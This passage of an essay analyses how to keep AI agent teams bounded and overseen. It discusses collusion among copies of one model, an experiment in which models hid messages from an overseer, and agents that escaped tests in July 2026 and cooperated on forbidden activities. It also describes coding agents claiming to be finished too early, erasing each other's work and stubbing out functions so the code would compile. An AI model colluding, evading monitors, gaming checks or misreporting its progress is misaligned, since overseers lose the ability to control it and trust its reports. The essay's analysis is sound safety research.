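| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Incomplete |

Drexler points out that the conditions that hinder collusion are mostly good engineering anyway. Competing planners and independent critics, as in his open agency, already provide variety and opposed aims. Each system starts every problem with no memory of the last one, so the systems can't build up a relationship. If a deception works only when all ten critics keep quiet, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

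But one model may fill every role. Ten copies in the same situation may all make the same choice, and the deception would then succeed half the time. Drexler himself lists similarity among the conditions that help collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe how similar agents might cooperate even without communicating. An agent that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself can cooperate because it expects that the copy will probably make the same choice.

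Drexler considers a version of this worry, in which superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence and join forces. He replies that systems clever enough to do this would also deduce that there were others with different knowledge and opposing roles, and would see that collusion was risky. That is a reasonable answer if developers have used a variety of systems, but they have reasons not to. *Distributional AGI Safety* mentions that copies of one model may coordinate better than human groups because their aims conflict less.

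Hammond and colleagues observe that researchers have done little to test how well AI safety schemes resist collusion, but they do give an example from a market. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and their margins rose by 9% where they had competitors and by 28% where only two stations competed. This suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Each algorithm had the bounded task of setting prices for a station, and drivers paid more as a result.

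Restricting communication doesn't always work either. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers asked one model to hide a message in ordinary-looking text for a second model to decode. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18%, while the older GPT-2 couldn't do it. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so this is evidence that they can collude, not that they are inclined to.

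The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 cooperated without being instructed to. One internal model accounted for most of the activity, and the agents had similar assignments and could see each other's messages. Drexler would expect collusion under these conditions, despite the large number of agents. The incident is good evidence that similar agents can start working together on forbidden activities, but it doesn't test the mixture of different models and opposing roles that he recommends.

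### Faults that copies share

Copies can also fail together without cooperating. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 had a main guidance computer and a backup. Both ran software from Ariane 4, including a function that the new rocket didn't need. That function received an unexpected value, and both computers shut down, as they were designed to do after an error. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Leveson explains that the engineers had planned for random hardware failures, which a backup computer can handle. The backup couldn't protect against a mistake in the software's design because it ran the same software.

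ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a rule for this problem. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can sometimes replace one D requirement with two B requirements on separate parts, either of which could prevent the harm alone. But they must show that the parts are sufficiently independent, so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the other and no single cause can disable both. If they can't, both parts have to meet the D standard. Two copies of the same software don't normally qualify, since any design error would be in both.

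The arithmetic explains why the rule is so strict. Suppose each of two parts fails once in 1,000 uses, so that *p* = 0.001, and a share *β* of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both parts fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
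| All | 1 in 1,000 |

A common cause behind 1% of failures makes the pair about 11 times as likely to fail as the simple calculation suggests. The same applies to a pair of AI reviewers. A developer who adopted the car makers' rule would not count a second reviewer as added protection until tests had shown that the two miss different errors.

Many projects would have trouble passing such a test. Hammond and colleagues expect a few similar models to power many agents, since few companies can afford to train the most capable ones. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few models a cognitive monoculture and warn that it could cause cascading failures. Adding different backup systems also adds complexity, because something has to decide between them when they disagree. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem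 came from the part that managed the two versions, and none came from the simpler control software.

### Who answers for the whole

A military communications satellite ended up in a useless orbit in April 1999 because an engineer had entered one wrong number in the software of the Titan rocket's upper stage. Leveson reports that several people handled parts of the process for preparing these numbers, but each fully understood only their own part, and investigators couldn't find anyone in charge of the whole process. Nobody had the job of checking the rotation figure that the software reported on launch day. It was zero, which was a clear warning, because the software should have sensed the Earth's rotation while the rocket stood on the pad.

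It could become even harder to tell who is responsible when AI agents delegate work to other agents. If a user's assistant gives work to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C, the user can't realistically audit C. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes making each agent answerable to the one above it for everything it passes down. B would check C's work and send the assistant a signed record of the result, and the assistant would check whether B's checking was reliable. At certain points in a long chain, which the paper calls liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the user for new authority.

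An AI agent can't pay damages, so a person or a company has to be responsible for what it does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that ties an agent to its human owner. The owner issues it for one agent, with a particular permission. It expires automatically after a fixed period, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

Knowing who owns each agent doesn't settle who is liable for what the agents do together. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user intended a harm, or could reasonably have expected it, the law may not hold either responsible. This will often be true of harm from an unforeseen interaction between agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity, so a victim doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. This would suit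 a satellite project run by one company, but it is harder to apply to agents from 50 companies that deal with each other in an open market.

A project therefore needs someone responsible for its total effect, who monitors the combined spending, access and consequences and can stop the work. That person also needs enough time for the job. NASA once assigned a person full-time to direct operations of the solar observatory SOHO, but this had shrunk to less than 10% of one person's time before controllers lost contact with the spacecraft in 1998. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against giving people responsibility without real control, which leaves them mainly to take the blame.

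No person could follow thousands of fast agents without help, so AI systems would probably do much of the monitoring. A monitoring system would need to see nearly the whole project, which dividing the work was supposed to make unnecessary. But its authority could be limited to pausing the work and calling a person. It couldn't spend money, assign tasks or restart anything by itself.

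## How AI-run projects are organised now, and the pull towards larger tasks

Developers at Anthropic and at Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, have published detailed accounts of several projects that teams of AI agents carried out in 2025 and 2026. They describe which limits they set and which they later removed. The developers had commercial reasons to emphasise success, but they also report many failures.

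### A research team with an effort budget

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of Claude that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the search and gives parts of the question to subagents, which work at the same time. Another agent then matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

Early versions divided the work badly. The lead agent sometimes gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The system also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

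The engineers responded by making the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and clear boundaries. They also wrote effort limits into the lead agent's prompt, but did not enforce them. Finding a simple fact should take one agent 3 to 10 tool calls, and a comparison should take two to four subagents 10 to 15 calls each.

On Anthropic's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. Some of this gain may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used four times as many. On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

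Anthropic thought at the time that most coding was a poor fit for agent teams because fewer of its parts could run in parallel. Within a year, developers were using much larger agent teams for coding.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Wilson Lin of Cursor wanted AI agents to build a web browser from scratch, which has many subsystems that have to work together. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single agent soon lost track of the work and kept reporting success long before it had finished.

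Lin then tried a team of agents with equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. Only one agent could change the file at a time, so 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* adds that the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole project. Putting one agent in charge of planning, assigning, reviewing and merging didn't work either. That agent paused at random, did the work itself and claimed to be finished too early.

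The design that worked is a task tree, in which a root planner is responsible for the whole assignment and writes no code. It can hand part of the assignment to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, changes its own copy of the code and sends back a note with results, concerns and any departures from the plan. Hundreds of agents ran this way for about a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code.

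Lin removed some of the checks during the project. One agent had approved every merge, which left hundreds of workers waiting. Requiring perfect code before every commit (a saved change) also meant that a single typo could stop the whole project while agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it. Lin decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and clean up the code before any release.

The browser proved that the approach could work but, as Lin later wrote, "fell far short of polished software". Lin blames some of its faults on the instructions. A vague request to implement web standards led agents to work at length on features that hardly anyone uses, and the first version had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser.

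In July 2026 Cursor published a better test. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes having agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or the original code, and didn't know that Lin would grade the result on millions of database queries. After four hours, the databases built by four versions of an improved system answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly. All four eventually reached 100%.

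With the model Grok 4.5, the old system's agents saved 68,000 changes in the first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new system's, but they also ran into more than 70,000 conflicts with each other's work. Planners that had no information about each other built three separate packages for the same database language. In the new system, planners had to make the design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents and ensure that planners in different branches didn't decide the same question. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

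Lin also let workers make a focused change outside their assigned scope if they left a comment explaining it, because they had tended to avoid changing core code even when it needed changing. Code that depended on the old version would then fail to compile, and the agents responsible for that code would find the comment. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves each worker to judge when to go beyond its scope.

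### A compiler built in an endless loop

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project from February 2026 that had no planner. He told 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, and to keep going until the compiler was perfect. Whenever a session ended, a script started another. Each agent chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a small text file.

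The agents ran in isolated environments without internet access, but their assignment had no stopping point. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The work cost just under $20,000, about $10 per session.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Tests also determined how well the work could be divided. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But building Linux was a single large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

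Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, Claude's compiler had made a mistake in the selected files. Different agents could then look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked when Claude's compiler compiled only one of them but failed when it compiled both, so the agents still needed a way to find those pairs.

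The finished compiler produced slower code than GCC does with all optimisations turned off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. The compiler expert Chris Lattner called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

### Rewriting a product in use

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

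Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Each task usually covered one file, which averaged about 370 lines. One agent translated the file, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning. As many as 64 agents worked at once.

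About two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work, so Sumner had Claude add a rule against them. Later, when their job was to get the code to compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Some of Bun's tests use so much memory and processing power that instructions alone weren't enough to contain them, so Sumner enforced limits on both. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

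Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days, and usually corrected the process instead of the code. The full test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on six platforms. Sumner then confirmed that the tests had really run before merging the new version. The work cost about $165,000, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

The new version fixed 128 bugs but introduced at least 19, all since repaired. One came from a line that looks nearly the same in both languages. The line performs an action inside a check, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the released program, so the action never happened.

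### The projects and the five limits

The table compares four of these projects with the limits that define a bounded task.

| Limit | Research feature | Browser | Compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One question, divided by topic | A whole browser, one task per worker | A whole compiler; agents chose their own tasks | The same program in a new language, mostly file by file |
| Time | Until the lead agent had enough | About a week | None | Until every test passed |
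| Resources | Suggested numbers of agents and tool calls | One large machine, with memory caps | 16 agents | Up to 64 agents, with caps for heavy tests |
| Authority | Search, and start subagents | Change the shared code without approval | Do anything inside an isolated environment | Save changes to particular files; Sumner merged them |
| Permitted effects | A written report | A later run banned certain libraries | No contact with the internet | The program should behave as before |

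Scope was the best-defined limit, especially for individual workers. Deadlines were rare, and most assignments ended when an agent or a test indicated the work was complete. Permitted effects needed little attention because nearly everything happened inside a code repository, where people can undo changes. An agent that orders satellite parts or emails suppliers would need much more detailed limits.

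People chose the projects and wrote the top-level instructions, but they did little of the detailed work of dividing them into tasks. Planning agents divided up the question and the browser project, and the agents on the compiler project found their own tasks. The Bun project was the only one in which a person designed most of the process, and even there Claude wrote the workflows.

### Longer time horizons

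METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

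A coordinator normally wants a success rate well above 50%. Suppose that a model's chance of failing is the same in every hour of work. With a horizon of *H* hours, it then completes a task of *t* hours with probability

2⁻ᵗᐟᴴ,

so the longest task it completes 90% of the time is about 0.152*H*. The table applies this to a project with 1,000 hours of skilled work, and counts the coordinating tasks needed if the leaf tasks form groups of ten.

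| Time horizon | Longest task at 90% success | Leaf tasks | Coordinating tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 minutes | 6,579 | 731 |
| 5 hours | 46 minutes | 1,316 | 146 |
| 12 hours | 1.8 hours | 548 | 61 |
| 27 hours | 4.1 hours | 244 | 27 |

The middle rows match estimates for two real models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later.

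Going from the first row to the last cuts the number of leaf tasks by a factor of 27, which saves a lot of coordination. But if people check the work only at the end of each task, an agent can do 27 times as much between checks. It can also take a longer series of unauthorised actions, as happened in the hacking tests of July 2026.

The exact numbers are uncertain, with a plausible range for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

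Making tasks very small may also help less than the table suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30. Cutting a half-hour job into three-minute pieces may therefore leave each piece nearly as hard as the whole job.

Models also do worse when success is harder to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that can be trusted with four hours of programming may need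 much closer supervision when it plans a project.

AI-run projects still divide work among agents, even though models can now handle longer tasks. Bun's agents mostly worked on one file at a time, although the model could have taken on much more. Lin suspects that division helps mainly because planners don't fill their context with details and workers don't have to remember the whole project. But the assignments that people hand over have grown. Lin writes that with teams of agents "the unit of work becomes the spec", meaning the full description of what to build.

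### Drexler's argument about incentives

Drexler argued in 2019 that developers would have little reason to give whole specifications to a single all-purpose agent and stop reviewing the intermediate work. People value AI systems for the services they provide, and different services need different abilities. An all-purpose agent would do the same work but make it harder for developers to compare competing systems or have one check another.

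He also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions when AI systems can offer them options to choose from. In his view, human oversight does not have to slow AI research, because people can guide and monitor it from outside the main loop.

Critics reply that general models have already replaced many specialised services. Drexler published his report just before companies began to train one large model on a broad range of text and adapt it to many uses. A later critic, who still agreed with much of the report, illustrated the economics with invented numbers. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, automating ten costs $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, automating the same ten costs about $1 trillion, and each further task adds only $1 billion.

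AI services therefore depend on a few companies' models and risk sharing the same faults. This matters less for keeping tasks bounded, because a general model can still work on a small task.

Review slows a project directly because it takes time. If an agent finishes a piece of work in ten minutes and a person needs 30 minutes to review it, a company that reviews each piece before starting the next will take four times as long as one that reviews none. Reviewing one piece in ten raises the average time by only 30%. METR (2026) similarly argues that a model's time horizon doesn't show how much the model speeds up research unless one also measures the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

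The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems which only advise people would lose out to systems that act. He reasoned that waiting for a person is slow, and that a system that can choose its own experiments and calculations should also learn and reason better. This is a strong argument for building agents but a weaker one for giving them open-ended goals, because an agent with a fixed assignment can still run experiments all week.

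Buyers may still want open-ended delegation, because specifying every limit also takes work. A customer would often rather ask for a good browser than list everything it must and mustn't do. Carlini told the agents to keep going until the compiler was perfect, which shows how easily a developer can leave out the stopping point when the agents are isolated and the tests are good.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

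Drexler was right that dividing the work would be worthwhile. Lin's single agent failed at the browser, and so did the agent that had to plan, supervise and judge everything. Using different models for different jobs can also save money. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the SQLite project cost $2,234 when Fable 5 only planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the coding. It cost $20,057 when Fable 5 worked without Composer. Lin graded the expensive run only informally, so the comparison of quality is less certain.

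Composer is also evidence for the critics' view, because it is a specialised version of a general open-weight model. According to Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, Cursor's reasoning is that a model has limited capacity, so devoting all of it to programming makes it better at programming and cheaper to run. But specialisation didn't always help. Lin found that the general model GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding, although GPT-5.2 was also newer.

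The evidence on human control is less favourable to Drexler. Lin removed a merge check because it slowed the work, and the browser agents ran for a week without anyone approving a step. In the SQLite project, AI planners made the design decisions. Sumner's work on Bun fits Drexler's idea of guiding from outside the loop, but one expert had to watch it closely for most of 11 days, and Bun already had an excellent test suite.

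Ordinary use was much more cautious, at least until recently. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in commercial use took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. This may be because companies want to keep control, or only because they didn't yet trust the models of 2025 with longer tasks. If the second explanation is right, the number of steps should rise along with time horizons.

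Drexler predicts that people will keep strategic decisions even when AI systems can make them better, but no project has yet tested this. People still made the largest choices in all of these projects. Sumner, for example, decided to translate the whole program at once and keep its old structure, and Lin credits people with the taste, judgement and direction in Cursor's research. But METR's results suggest that models are still weak at this kind of judgement, so companies currently lose little by leaving such decisions to people.
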